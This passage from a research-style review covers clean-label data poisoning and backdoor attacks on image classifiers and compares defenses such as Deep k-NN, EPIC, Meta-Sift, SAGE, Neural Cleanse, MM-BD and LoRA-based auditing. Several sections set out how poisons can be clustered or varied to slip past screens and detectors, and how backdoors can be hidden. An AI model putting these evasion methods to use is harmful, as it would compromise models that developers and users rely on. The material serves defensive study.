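With 50 poisons instead of 500, the share falls to about 2%. Human reviewers did poorly on clean-label poisons, so someone checking the flagged images by eye would have little chance of telling the poisoned ones from the clean ones.

The defender could discard all 2,950 images and keep 94% of the data, but 25 poisons would remain. Narcissus reached a 97% success rate on CIFAR-10 with that many. The comparison is rough, because the 25 remaining poisons would need to have their triggers intact, but it shows that catching 95% of the poisons may not stop an attack.

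Spectral signatures also discard many clean images if the defender does not know which class is poisoned. A defender who expects up to 500 poisons would remove the 750 highest-scoring images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 images in total, of which at most 500 are poisons. With a lower estimate, the defender would remove fewer clean images but could leave more poisons behind.

### Five screens compared with random selection

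A defender who only needs a clean reference set does not have to find every poisoned example. Zeng and colleagues tested whether five automated screens could produce such a set by selecting the 100 least suspicious images from each CIFAR-10 class. The table shows how many of the 100 images selected from the attacked class were clean, averaged over repeated runs for methods that involve randomness.

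| Selection method | Feature collision | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 90 | 90 |
| Distance to class mean, in pixels | 90 | 90 |
| Distance to a reconstructed class image | 72.7 | 0 |
| Spectral signature | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Early training loss | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Self-influence | 91.7 | 88.3 |

No screen beat random selection on both attacks, so a defender who did not know which attack to expect could not rely on any of them. Pixel distance did no better than chance on either attack, as the earlier calculation suggested.

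Unlike the usual loss screen, the early-loss method treats low loss as suspicious, because networks often learn backdoors unusually quickly. This improved the selection slightly for feature collision but made it worse for Narcissus. The self-influence method measures how much an image affects the model's error on that same image and treats low values as suspicious.

The score of zero means that every image the method selected from the attacked class was a Narcissus poison. The method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a network trained on the contaminated data, then selects the images closest to it. The Narcissus trigger is a concentrated version of the class's features, so the reconstruction probably contained something like the trigger, which would have made the poisons look like the most typical members of the class.

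Distance screens did better when the attacker had changed only the labels. In that test, pixel distance selected 92 clean images out of 100 and distance to the reconstructed image selected 93.3, compared with 83.3 for random selection. The difference between an image from the wrong class and the rest can be much larger than a faint alteration.

Even the screen that did best against Narcissus would leave six poisons in a reference set of 1,000 images, if the other nine classes were clean. Eight wrongly labeled poisons were enough to defeat I-BAU, a backdoor-removal method. The comparison covers only the images each screen ranks least suspicious, so it does not show how many poisons each would catch among the images it ranks most suspicious.

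### Poisons designed to pass the screens

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to evade these screens, but Koh and colleagues designed three that were. Their attacker added 3% poisoned data, and the defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class before training. The researchers tested each attack against the five screens separately and judged it by its result against the screen that limited it most.

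The poisons raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%. The screens stopped all the existing attacks the team tried.

The attacks combined two methods, one of which was to place many poisons close together. With k = 5, the nearest-neighbor screen scores each example by its distance to the fifth-nearest example, so six poisons in almost the same place all get low scores. A tight group also has more influence on the model's fit, which lowers the loss on those poisons. It can pull one of the data's main directions toward it, which lowers their singular-value residuals.

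An attacker can group the poisons without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common kinds of binary linear classifier, an attacker can replace a set of different poisons with as many copies as needed of two poisons, one per class, and get the same trained weights. The proof assumes that the screen's limits stay fixed and that any point between two permitted points is also permitted. The attacker could add a little noise to each copy so that a defender can't simply delete duplicates.

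Grouping poisoned examples together does not help an attacker get past the distance-to-class-mean and slab screens, because poisons that make up 3% of the data can hardly move the class means. For these screens, the attacker worked out which positions would pass and searched among them for the most damaging poisons.

Koh and colleagues state that these attacks are not strictly clean-label. The attacker chose both the inputs and the labels, and a person might notice that a poison was mislabeled or that its words did not form a real email. The attacks also raised the overall error instead of changing the result for one target, and all the models were linear. The attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training method. The experiments are therefore evidence of how screens can fail, but not of how often clean-label poisons would pass them.

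Fifty clean-label poisons crafted by feature collision and aimed at the same airplane image lie close together in the feature space used to craft them, so each has many near neighbors. A screen that measures only the distance to those neighbors would not flag them, although one that compared their labels might.

The screens also worked well on some of Koh and colleagues' datasets. The attack they tested on images hardly affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and it raised the error on dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets were easier to attack because they had more dimensions and less clearly separated classes. The loss screen also became much more effective when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function than the attacker expected. Koh and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare for this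 by choosing poisons with a lower loss, so that they would still pass if the defender's model was somewhat different.

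## Which detectors were built for clean-label poisons, and how well do they work?

Detectors built for clean-label poisons can stop most triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, but each has a serious drawback. SAGE, published in 2026, finds nearly all the poisons and discards few clean images, but the defender must already have identified two of the poisons. The detectors that don't need known poisons either miss most of the poisons or discard a large part of the data. Clean-label backdoors are harder to stop than triggerless attacks, even with SAGE.

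### Comparing an image's label with its neighbors' labels

A poison made by feature collision might be labeled "dog" but lie among the fish in feature space. Deep k-NN, a defense by Peri and colleagues, is designed to catch this mismatch. It computes the features of every training image, finds each image's *k* nearest neighbors, and discards the image if another label is more common among those neighbors than its own.

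The result depends on *k* and on how many poisons lie close together. Suppose a training set has 50 ordinary dog images and 50 fish images in two separate groups, and the attacker's poisons form a tight cluster among the fish. Each poison's nearest neighbors are the other poisons, then the fish, then the ordinary dogs. The table shows the "dog" and "fish" votes among one poison's neighbors.

| *k* | 5 poisons | 20 poisons | 60 poisons |
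|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4–1, kept | 5–0, kept | 5–0, kept |
| 9 | 4–5, discarded | 9–0, kept | 9–0, kept |
| 50 | 4–46, discarded | 19–31, discarded | 50–0, kept |
| 100 | 50–50, kept | 50–50, kept | 59–41, kept |

The defense fails if *k* is too small, because a poison's nearest neighbors are then mostly other poisons with the same label. It also fails if *k* is too large, because the neighbors then include enough ordinary dogs for the poison to survive. With five poisons and *k* = 100, every real fish would also have 49 neighbors labeled "fish" and 51 labeled "dog", so the defender would discard all the fish and keep the poisons. With 60 poisons, no value of *k* works, because the poisons outnumber the fish.

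Peri and colleagues expect the method to work when *k* is more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number, so the researchers recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the size of a class. The method became unreliable when the target image's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, but duplicating that class's images fixed this.

In the original tests, Deep k-NN caught 799 of 800 feature collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. It caught all 510 convex polytope poisons but discarded 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded once these images were removed. Both tests used features from networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which a defender may not have.

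The team that designed bullseye polytope found that its poisons were harder to catch than those of convex polytope. With ten poisons among about 500 images and *k* = 8, Deep k-NN lowered bullseye polytope's success rate only from 57.75% to 31.25%, while convex polytope's fell from 51.25% to 3.25%. Raising *k* to 22 stopped both attacks almost completely, so the weaker result was mainly due to *k* being too small. With *k* = 22, about two thirds of the roughly 31 discarded images were clean.

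Deep k-NN has two other weaknesses that are harder to fix. In the same team's tests, it missed most poisons when they outnumbered the images in the target's class (last column of the table). It also did worse when the target belonged to none of the training classes. With a flower as the target, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at *k* = 50, because the training set had no flower class to outvote the poisons.

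### Discarding images with isolated gradients

Gradient-matching poisons need not lie near the target in feature space, so Deep k-NN can miss them. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) instead examine each image's gradient, which determines how it changes the network's weights during training. An ordinary dog image has a gradient similar to those of many other dog images. An effective poison has to change the weights as the mislabeled target would, so its gradient differs from those of its own class. Each poison also starts from a different base image, and the researchers found that the gradients of effective poisons soon came to differ from one another.

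Their detector, EPIC, removes such isolated images while the network trains:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period, which lasted 10 to 30 passes through the data in the from-scratch tests.
2. Compute a gradient for every image. To save time, EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative images, S, that makes the sum over all images i of min_{j∈S} ‖g_i − g_j‖ as small as possible. Here g is an image's gradient. The representatives make up 10–30% of the data.
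4. Match every image to the representative with the closest gradient, and discard any representative that has no match except itself.
5. Train on the remaining images for a few more passes and repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose the gradients in one class were the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 20. The best three representatives would be the images at 2, 8 and 20. The image at 20 would have no match, so EPIC would discard it. But if the attacker placed another poison at 20.5, the two would match and EPIC would keep both.

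In the original test, EPIC cut gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1% across 100 poisoned datasets, but test accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. In transfer learning, it cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy. It cut Sleeper Agent's success rate from 79% to about 12%. In a shorter training run, Deep k-NN cut gradient matching's success rate only from 25% to 21%.

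Choosing more representatives makes EPIC stricter. Raising their share from 10% to 30% lowered gradient matching's success rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, but also lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 87%. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman say an attacker might evade EPIC by making poisons with similar gradients, as in the example. They argue that doing this throughout training would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

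### Splitting the data to find a clean part

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to select a reference set of about 1,000 clean images from a contaminated training set. It relies on the expectation that a model trained only on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. The method therefore looks for the part of the data, B, that maximizes

Σ_{z∉B} L(θ*(B), z), where θ*(B) is the θ that minimizes Σ_{z∈B} L(θ, z)

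Here z is a labeled image and L is the loss. The defender looks for a B such that a model trained on B has as high a loss as possible on the remaining data. The method assumes that most images are clean and requires B to contain at least half the data, so B should be the clean part.

Because there are too many possible splits to try, Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in B. A very small network calculates this weight from the image's loss. During one pass through the data, the method alternately trains the classifier on the weighted images and adjusts the small network to increase the loss on images with low weights. It does this five times, then calculates weights for randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. It averages each image's weights and selects the images with the highest averages in each class.

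In the main CIFAR-10 tests, none of the 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected was a poison under any of the 12 attacks, three of which were clean-label. The selected images were still all clean when Zeng and colleagues let an attacker who knew the method and all the data adjust the poisons to get higher weights. However, Meta-Sift cannot clean a whole training set. On a set of about 39,000 traffic-sign images poisoned by Narcissus, its selection stayed highly accurate only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, which is too few to train a good model.

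### Comparing images with known poisons

SAGE uses known poisons as well as known clean images. Han and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, so that images with the same label get similar features, and then apply it unchanged to the suspect data. The default reference set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, with 20 verified clean images (two from each class) and two verified poisons.

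For each remaining image i, SAGE computes

ĝ_i = Σ_{j∈G} exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)) g_j / Σ_{j∈G} exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j))

G is the reference set, z is an image's features, and g_j is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a known clean image. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way. The scale τ controls how much more the most similar references count. The score is the share of poisons among the references, weighted by similarity, and the defender discards an image if its score is at least 0.5.

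Suppose a frog image has a similarity of 0.7 to both known poisons, 0.6 to the two clean frogs and 0.1 to the other 18 clean images. With τ = 13, its score is 0.78 and the defender discards it. With τ = 3.5, the 18 dissimilar images still have considerable weight, so the score is 0.36 and the defender keeps it. SAGE learns τ while training on CIFAR-100. Han and colleagues report a value of about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another for what appear to be the same settings, so it isn't clear which value produced their results.

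### The four detectors against the same attacks

Han and colleagues ran the most recent test of all four detectors on the same attacks. They used 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran 20 trials per setting. The developer trains only the last layer in the feature collision and bullseye polytope attacks, and the whole network in gradient matching. Each table cell gives the attack's success rate after the defense, then the number of poisons the defense discarded.

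| Attack and bound (ε) | No defense | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 15% | 0%; 490 of 995 | 0%; 34 of 221 | 0%; 388 of 9,192 | 15%; 37 of 1,000 |
| Feature collision, 16 | 25% | 0%; 497 of 769 | 10%; 85 of 273 | 0%; 454 of 9,190 | 25%; 42 of 1,000 |
| Feature collision, 22 | 35% | 0%; 496 of 831 | 10%; 115 of 303 | 0%; 374 of 9,196 | 35%; 30 of 1,000 |
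| Bullseye polytope, 8 | 100% | 0%; 500 of 847 | 20%; 65 of 252 | 10%; 448 of 9,243 | 25%; 70 of 1,000 |
| Bullseye polytope, 16 | 100% | 0%; 496 of 832 | 0%; 176 of 363 | 15%; 481 of 9,237 | 35%; 84 of 1,000 |
| Bullseye polytope, 22 | 95% | 0%; 500 of 858 | 10%; 219 of 406 | 0%; 427 of 9,290 | 40%; 105 of 1,000 |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% | 0–5%; 482 of 844 | 10%; 19 of 205 | 10%; 58 of 19,405 | 20%; 24 of 1,000 |
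| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% | 5%; 480 of 897 | 10%; 39 of 225 | 5%; 60 of 20,174 | 40%; 51 of 1,000 |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% | 0–5%; 496 of 827 | 5%; 56 of 242 | 5%; 57 of 20,002 | 60%; 59 of 1,000 |

Some of these defenses allow the same attack success rate but discard very different amounts of training data. Gradient matching at a bound of 16 succeeds 5% of the time against both SAGE and EPIC, but SAGE discards about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000, or 40% of the training set. With 20 trials, 5% is a single successful attack, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little.

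Deep k-NN works better than the low number of poisons it caught suggests. Attacks succeeded only 0–20% of the time after filtering, and the method discarded only about 187 clean images in every setting and needed no examples of known poisons. It found far fewer feature collision poisons than in the original tests, probably because the attacks in those tests laid a faint copy of the target over each poison. Under a strict perturbation bound, many poisons may never get close enough to the target to have neighbors with a different label.

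The comparison is less fair to Meta-Sift, which was designed to select a small clean set. Han and colleagues instead used it to discard the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

In the gradient-matching results, accuracy also fell, from about 95% without a defense to about 90% with Deep k-NN, which discarded less than 0.5% of the images. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, so the models with and without a defense may have differed in some other part of their training. That difference could also account for some of the fall in attack success. In the earlier test by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, Deep k-NN hardly affected gradient matching.

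On Tiny ImageNet, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded in 30% of trials without a defense, 10% with SAGE, 20% with Deep k-NN and 30% with EPIC. SAGE found only about half of the 250 poisons. EPIC had stopped the same attack completely in its designers' test, which covered only ten poisoned datasets.

### Why removing some of the poisons can be enough

Some defenses in the table stop most attacks while leaving most of the poisons in place, perhaps because many poisons contribute little. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman tried different combinations from a set of 500 poisons to find the smallest group that still made the attack succeed. When the attack was gradient matching and the network was trained from scratch, this group was 8% of the poisons, or about 40 images. The attacker has to match a gradient with a huge number of entries by making tiny changes to images, and this works well for only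 a few base images.

This may be why EPIC can stop gradient matching while removing so few poisons. Discarding 20,174 images at random would remove about 200 of the 500 poisons, but EPIC removed only 60. The ineffective poisons have similar gradients and form large groups, which EPIC keeps. If the 60 it removed included most of the effective ones, the attack would fail.

In transfer learning, about 90% of the bullseye polytope poisons were effective. The attack then depends on many poisons acting together, so removing a modest share of them can make it fail. At a bound of 8, Deep k-NN removed only 13% of these poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. Accuracy did not fall in this test, so a difference in training is a less likely explanation for the drop.

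Removing some of the poisons can stop an attack or leave it intact, because the attack may depend on only some of them. If 40 poisons are enough, a detector that finds 460 of 500 could still miss the 40 that the attack needs. A defender can't tell which poisons are effective without knowing the target, so the number found is only a rough guide to whether the attack will fail.

### Results on clean-label backdoors

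Han and colleagues also tested SAGE on Narcissus and on three versions of Wicked Oddities, the attack that poisons unusual members of the target class. Each attack altered 500 images. They compared SAGE with activation clustering and three other defenses. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by rescaling the features to make poisons stand out. Confusion Training mixes the suspect data with randomly mislabeled clean images, which makes it hard for the network to fit anything except the poisons. FLARE, published in 2025, combines unusual activations from all the network's layers, splits the images into two clusters and discards the more stable one.

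The table shows attack success rates, with accuracy on ordinary test images in parentheses.

| Defense | Narcissus | Wicked Oddities, patch | Wicked Oddities, blended picture | Wicked Oddities, wave pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% (95%) | 90% (95%) | 94% (95%) | 94% (95%) |
| SAGE | 13% (93%) | 27% (95%) | 46% (95%) | 34% (94%) |
| Activation clustering | 4% (90%) | 89% (95%) | 94% (94%) | 94% (94%) |
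| SPECTRE | 12% (90%) | 90% (94%) | 56% (94%) | 76% (94%) |
| Confusion Training | 10% (91%) | 81% (95%) | 57% (94%) | 76% (95%) |
| FLARE | 5% (54%) | 7% (55%) | 10% (46%) | 7% (49%) |

FLARE has the lowest attack success rates on all three versions of Wicked Oddities, but the resulting models misclassify about half of all ordinary images. SAGE keeps accuracy high and is the only other defense that substantially weakens all four attacks, though it works much less well against them than against triggerless attacks. A backdoor that works 27–46% of the time would still be useful to an attacker who can try again with another triggered image.

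### Where the known poisons come from

SAGE's results depend on having two correctly identified poisons, which ordinary inspection is poor at finding. If 1% of the training set were poisoned, reviewers with the error rates in the annotator study by Zeng and colleagues would have to inspect about 1,430 images to flag two poisons. They would also flag about 130 clean images and would not know which two of the roughly 132 flagged images were poisons.

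Han and colleagues therefore assume that a forensic expert examines the images carefully. They argue that checking a few dozen images this way is much easier than checking the hundreds or thousands that other defenses need. But a few dozen images may not include a poison, since a random sample of 22 from the same training set would contain none about 80% of the time.

SAGE's performance also depends on how the clean references are chosen. In a separate test with two from every class, it found most poisons and discarded about 180–220 clean images. When the clean references were drawn at random from the training set, it needed about five known poisons to detect poisons as well, and it discarded 1,500–2,200 clean images.

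The researchers did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean references is a poison. The formula suggests that the detector might still catch other poisons. If a poison resembled the poisoned reference as closely as it resembled the two known poisons, and hardly resembled the other references, its score would fall to about 0.67, still above the cutoff. With two poisoned references, it would fall to about 0.5.

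An attacker who expects SAGE could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two known examples would be of little help in finding the rest. Han and colleagues consider this the most basic threat to their method, though they expect that varying the poisons would make each one less effective. The attacker could also make poisons resemble clean images in SAGE's feature space. This is harder without the network's weights or knowledge of which images the defender will verify, but CIFAR-100 is public, so an attacker could train a similar network as a substitute. None of these attacks has been tested against SAGE, so its high detection rates apply only to attackers who did not prepare for it.

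### Tracing the poisons after an error

After an attack succeeds, the misclassified image can help identify the training examples that caused the error. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from such an error and repeatedly clusters the training data, ruling out groups that were not responsible until the poisons remain. Shan and colleagues report that it withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

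Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, instead score each training example by its influence on the error. The developer has to save copies of the model during training. The score for training example i is then

Σ_t η_t cos(g_i, g_target)

where t runs over the saved copies and η_t is the size of the training steps at that point. The gradients g_i and g_target come from the training example and the misclassified image, with the latter given its wrong label. A high score means that training on the example repeatedly pushed the model toward the error.

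Earlier influence scores also depended on the size of the gradients. A network soon fits a poison well, which makes the poison's gradient small, so those scores could miss it. The new score uses the cosine, which compares only the gradients' directions. In a test with 50 convex polytope poisons among 25,000 images, it identified most of the poisons and separated them from clean images better than Deep k-NN did.

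The defender removes the examples with unusually high scores, retrains the model and checks the image again, repeating this until the model no longer gives the wrong label. The procedure therefore always corrects the original error, so a more useful measure is how many clean images it discards. An attacker could plant examples that cause the defender to remove too much data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the defender removes before a person investigates.

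The same scores can help find the target before anyone notices an error. Most test images have many weak influences and few strong ones, but a target has unusually many strong ones. A defender can rank important test images by how many strong influences they have and investigate those at the top.

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, February 2026) presents a simpler but less convincing method. It takes all training images with the label wrongly given to the target and splits them into two clusters in feature space. The paper reports that the method found 95% of bullseye polytope poisons and that 99% of the images it flagged were poisons. The text describes the cluster closer to the target as the poisoned one, but the formal rule selects the farther one. The method would also be a poor fit for gradient matching, whose poisons need not lie near the target.

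In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a way to trace an error back to the participants responsible. It also reports that the methods of Shan and colleagues and of Hammoudeh and Lowd work less well in ordinary training when the data are unbalanced.

A developer could find the known poisons that SAGE needs by tracing one error to the most suspicious training examples and having an expert verify them. SAGE could then use those poisons to search for the rest. Han and colleagues mention incident response as a source of verified poisons, but in their experiments they gave SAGE poisons that were already correctly identified. Someone would also have to notice the first error and suspect an attack, which is difficult when a triggerless attack affects only one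 image.

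## Can the finished model reveal that it was poisoned?

Inspecting a finished model can expose many backdoors, but it works less well when the attacker kept the labels correct, and it helps very little against triggerless attacks. These limits matter most to people who download or buy a model, because they usually have its weights but not its training data.

Test accuracy does not reveal the poisoning. A triggerless attack can target a single image, which need not be in the test set. Even if it were, one changed prediction among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports that ten models with Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor averaged 91.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 91.61% average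 of ten clean models.

### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), search for the smallest patch that would make a model assign images of other classes to a given class c. They look for a pattern p and a mask m that minimize

average of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), c) + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean image and f is the model. The mask has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep the image) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). The first term is low when the model assigns the altered images to class c. The second term, the sum of the mask's values, keeps the patch small, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

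The defender runs this search for every class. Even a clean model has some patch that works for each class, so the evidence of a backdoor is one class with an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for nine classes of a CIFAR-10 model each add up to between 50 and 70, out of a possible 1,024, and the mask for "bird" adds up to 9. The attacker has probably planted a patch of about nine pixels that makes the model classify images as birds.

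A faint trigger that covers the whole picture does not stand out this way. To change every pixel by 16/255, the mask needs a value of at least 0.063 everywhere. These values add up to at least 64, which is no smaller than the masks for the clean classes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that Neural Cleanse works on patches but can miss triggers spread across the image.

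### Looking for an unusual margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid guessing what the trigger looks like. For each class, their method searches for the input, however meaningless, that maximizes the margin

g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x)

where g_c is the score that the model gives class c. The search starts from 30 random images and keeps the best result. If the largest margin would be very unlikely given the margins of the other classes, the method reports a backdoor. It needs no clean images.

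A simplified linear model shows why a backdoor should enlarge the margin. Suppose that after training, every image's labeled class scores at least τ higher than any other class. A clean car image then scores at least τ higher for "car" than for "bird". With the trigger added and the false label "bird", the same image must score at least τ higher for "bird" than for "car". The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, while ordinary images guarantee a margin of only τ.

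Correct labels remove half of that guarantee. On an image of a bird labeled "bird", the model's score for "bird" already leads by τ without the trigger, so the model can fit the poisoned image without using the trigger. For the attack to work later, the trigger only has to overcome the lead of "car" on a clean car image, which may be little more than τ. The target class may then have no larger margin than the others.

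Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested their method on Turner and colleagues' attack, using ten models at each poisoning rate. The rates are presumably shares of the target class, since each class makes up only 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

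Detection improved as the backdoor got stronger, but four of the ten models at the 1.5% rate passed inspection with a backdoor that worked about two thirds of the time. The method did worse in the class subspace paper's tests, detecting only 30% of models with the same kind of backdoor, which worked 89% of the time. Neural Cleanse detected none of these models, although it found 90% of backdoors planted with a small patch and false labels.

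### Fitting an adapter to each class

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for a backdoor in a model's weights instead of its outputs. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which retrains a model with little compute by freezing a layer's weights W and adding a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. They reason that a model needs only a small correction, in a direction already prominent in its weights, to adapt to something it has already learned. A backdoor is a learned shortcut to the target class, so adapting a backdoored model toward that class should be unusually easy.

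The auditor fits one adapter for each class and measures two things:

- **Energy**, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, is the size of the correction relative to the original weights.
- **Alignment**, ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖ΔW‖), is the cosine of the angle between the correction and the original weights.

The auditor then rescales alignment and energy to show how far each class lies from the median class. The score is alignment minus energy, so a class with alignment 2 units above the median and energy 1.5 units below it scores 3.5. The auditor does this twice, once with clean images of each class and once with synthetic images generated from the model. If the same class scores highest both times, the auditor treats it as the target. Otherwise, the auditor shortlists the top-scoring classes from both runs.

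With false labels on 20% of the training data, the method ranked the true target first in 86.7% of models, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. Energy alone reached 73.3%, and alignment alone reached 67.2%. When the two probes agreed, as they did for about 70% of the models, they were right 98.4% of the time.

But 20% is a lot of poison, and most clean-label attacks use 1% or less. On CIFAR-10, the method identified the target or put it on the short list in 96% of models at 20%, but in only 42% when the attacker altered 1% of the images.

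The method also raises false alarms. When Arazzi and Nocera ran it on 48 clean models, it reported a backdoor in 12. Ten of those 12 were among the 24 models with only ten classes, where the two probes' lists are more likely to overlap by chance. Repairing these clean models lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 4.7 at most.

### Finding the target by removal

The Narcissus attack, whose trigger is a concentrated version of the target class's features, defeated the method's main test. Arazzi and Nocera planted it in four CIFAR-10 networks with "bird" as the target class. The two probes gave different results on all four networks, and on three, neither identified "bird".

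| Network | Pick from clean images | Pick from synthetic images | Short list | Attack success after repair | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Airplane | Dog | Airplane, car, bird, dog | 0.1% | 89.6%, 87.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Dog | Truck | Bird, cat, dog, truck | 1.6% | 76.3%, 71.9% |
| VGG-19 | Dog | Frog | Dog, frog | 76.2% | 87.4%, 84.3% |
| Vision transformer | Frog | Bird | Bird, frog | 0% | 52.0%, 38.0% |

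The fallback is to try removing a backdoor from each class on the short list. For each candidate, the auditor trains the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger, as in a Neural Cleanse repair, but changes only a small adapter. The true target should be the only class whose repair stops the attack. On ResNet-18, repairing "bird" lowered the attack's success rate by 54 percentage points, while repairing the other three candidates did not lower it. The fallback found the target on three of the four networks but failed on VGG-19 because "bird" was not on the list.

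Choosing between candidates in this procedure requires measuring how often the attack succeeds, but Arazzi and Nocera assume an auditor who does not know the trigger and cannot activate the backdoor. They do not explain how such an auditor would measure this. Reconstructed triggers might not be a good substitute, because a working one exists for every class. The auditor could instead repair every class on the short list and lose some accuracy. Repairing all ten classes is impractical, because it lowered accuracy by 22 points on ResNet-18 and by 13 points on VGG-19, where the attack still succeeded every time.

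Arazzi and Nocera also built three detectors to look for whatever trace Narcissus might leave, and all three failed:

- One compared the sizes of reconstructed triggers. Every class had a trigger of about 30–50 pixels that worked about 96% of the time, and "bird" ranked only sixth smallest of ten on ResNet-18 and ninth on VGG-19.
- Another treated unusually low alignment as suspicious too, because "bird" tended to fall on that side. But a clean model produced a larger outlier (2.08 units) than the poisoned ones did (0.8–1.4), and the change cut detection of ordinary patch backdoors from 86% to 29%.
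- The last checked whether the same class stood out with three different kinds of synthetic images. On VGG-19, the alignment of "bird" was −1.02, 0.74 and −0.57 units, which averages out to almost nothing.

One study concludes that the target class of a Narcissus backdoor does not stand out statistically from the clean classes. It tested only one trigger on four networks, so other clean-label attacks may be easier to detect.

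### Detecting a backdoor without naming its target

Detecting a clean-label backdoor in a model may be easier than identifying the class it targets. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) skip the feature layers and feed random numbers into the model's final layers. Backdoors with false labels tend to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so the model assigns unusually many random points to that class. Clean-label backdoors may not produce this excess, so to detect them the team compares the model's average confidence in every class with the averages for known clean models.

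This version flagged 86 of 88 models with clean-label backdoors, including all 22 with Narcissus, and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models. This is consistent with Arazzi and Nocera's result, because the method does not identify the target class. Yu and colleagues also set its threshold using 24 backdoored and 10 clean models, which Arazzi and Nocera's auditor did not have. All the models in the test were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. Someone who downloads a single model with an unusual design would first have to train a similar collection.

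An attacker can evade the original version by training a clean model, freezing its final layers and then planting the backdoor in the rest. This lowered detection to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs. But the method requires control of training, which an attacker who only supplies images does not have.

### Ignoring the class's own features

Some classes are so distinctive that they have a large margin even in a clean model, which can hide a weak backdoor in another class. Class subspace orthogonalization, published in December 2025, tries to remove this natural part of the signal. Suppose a detector measures the length of each class's weight vector in a linear model. The target class's vector has a natural part of length 10 and a trigger part of length 3 at right angles to it, so its total length is √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4. A distinctive clean class's vector has only a natural part, of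 length 12, so that class looks more suspicious than the target. If the detector measures only in directions at right angles to each class's own images, the clean class drops to 0 and the target to 3.

Real networks don't separate this neatly, so the defender uses ten clean images per class to learn which features identify that class, then adds a penalty to the search whenever the constructed input resembles those features. Other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, can use the same penalty. The table shows how often MM-BD found the backdoor and its target class on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty.

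| Clean-label attack | MM-BD | MM-BD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack, 5% of training images | 30% | 76% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack, 10% of training images | 78% | 100% |
| Refool (a simulated reflection) | 76% | 94% |
| SIG (a wave pattern) | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 16% | 56% |

False alarms on clean models also fell, from 14% to 4%. Turner and colleagues' attack was still hard to find when the attacker had poisoned half the target class, or 5% of the training set.

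Narcissus remained the hardest of these attacks to detect. Its trigger resembles the target class's own features, so the penalty may also suppress part of the trigger. This explanation is uncertain, because the method still found at least 90% of backdoors in a test where the target class was "dog" and the trigger was made from a dog's face. But that attack used false labels, which may have left a stronger trace.

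### Mixing correct and false labels

The same paper introduces an attack that uses correctly labeled poisons to hide a dirty-label backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify cats as dogs when the image contains a small patch. Training on patched cats labeled "dog" also makes the model misclassify many patched horses and ships as dogs. To prevent this, the attacker adds patched images of those other classes with their correct labels.

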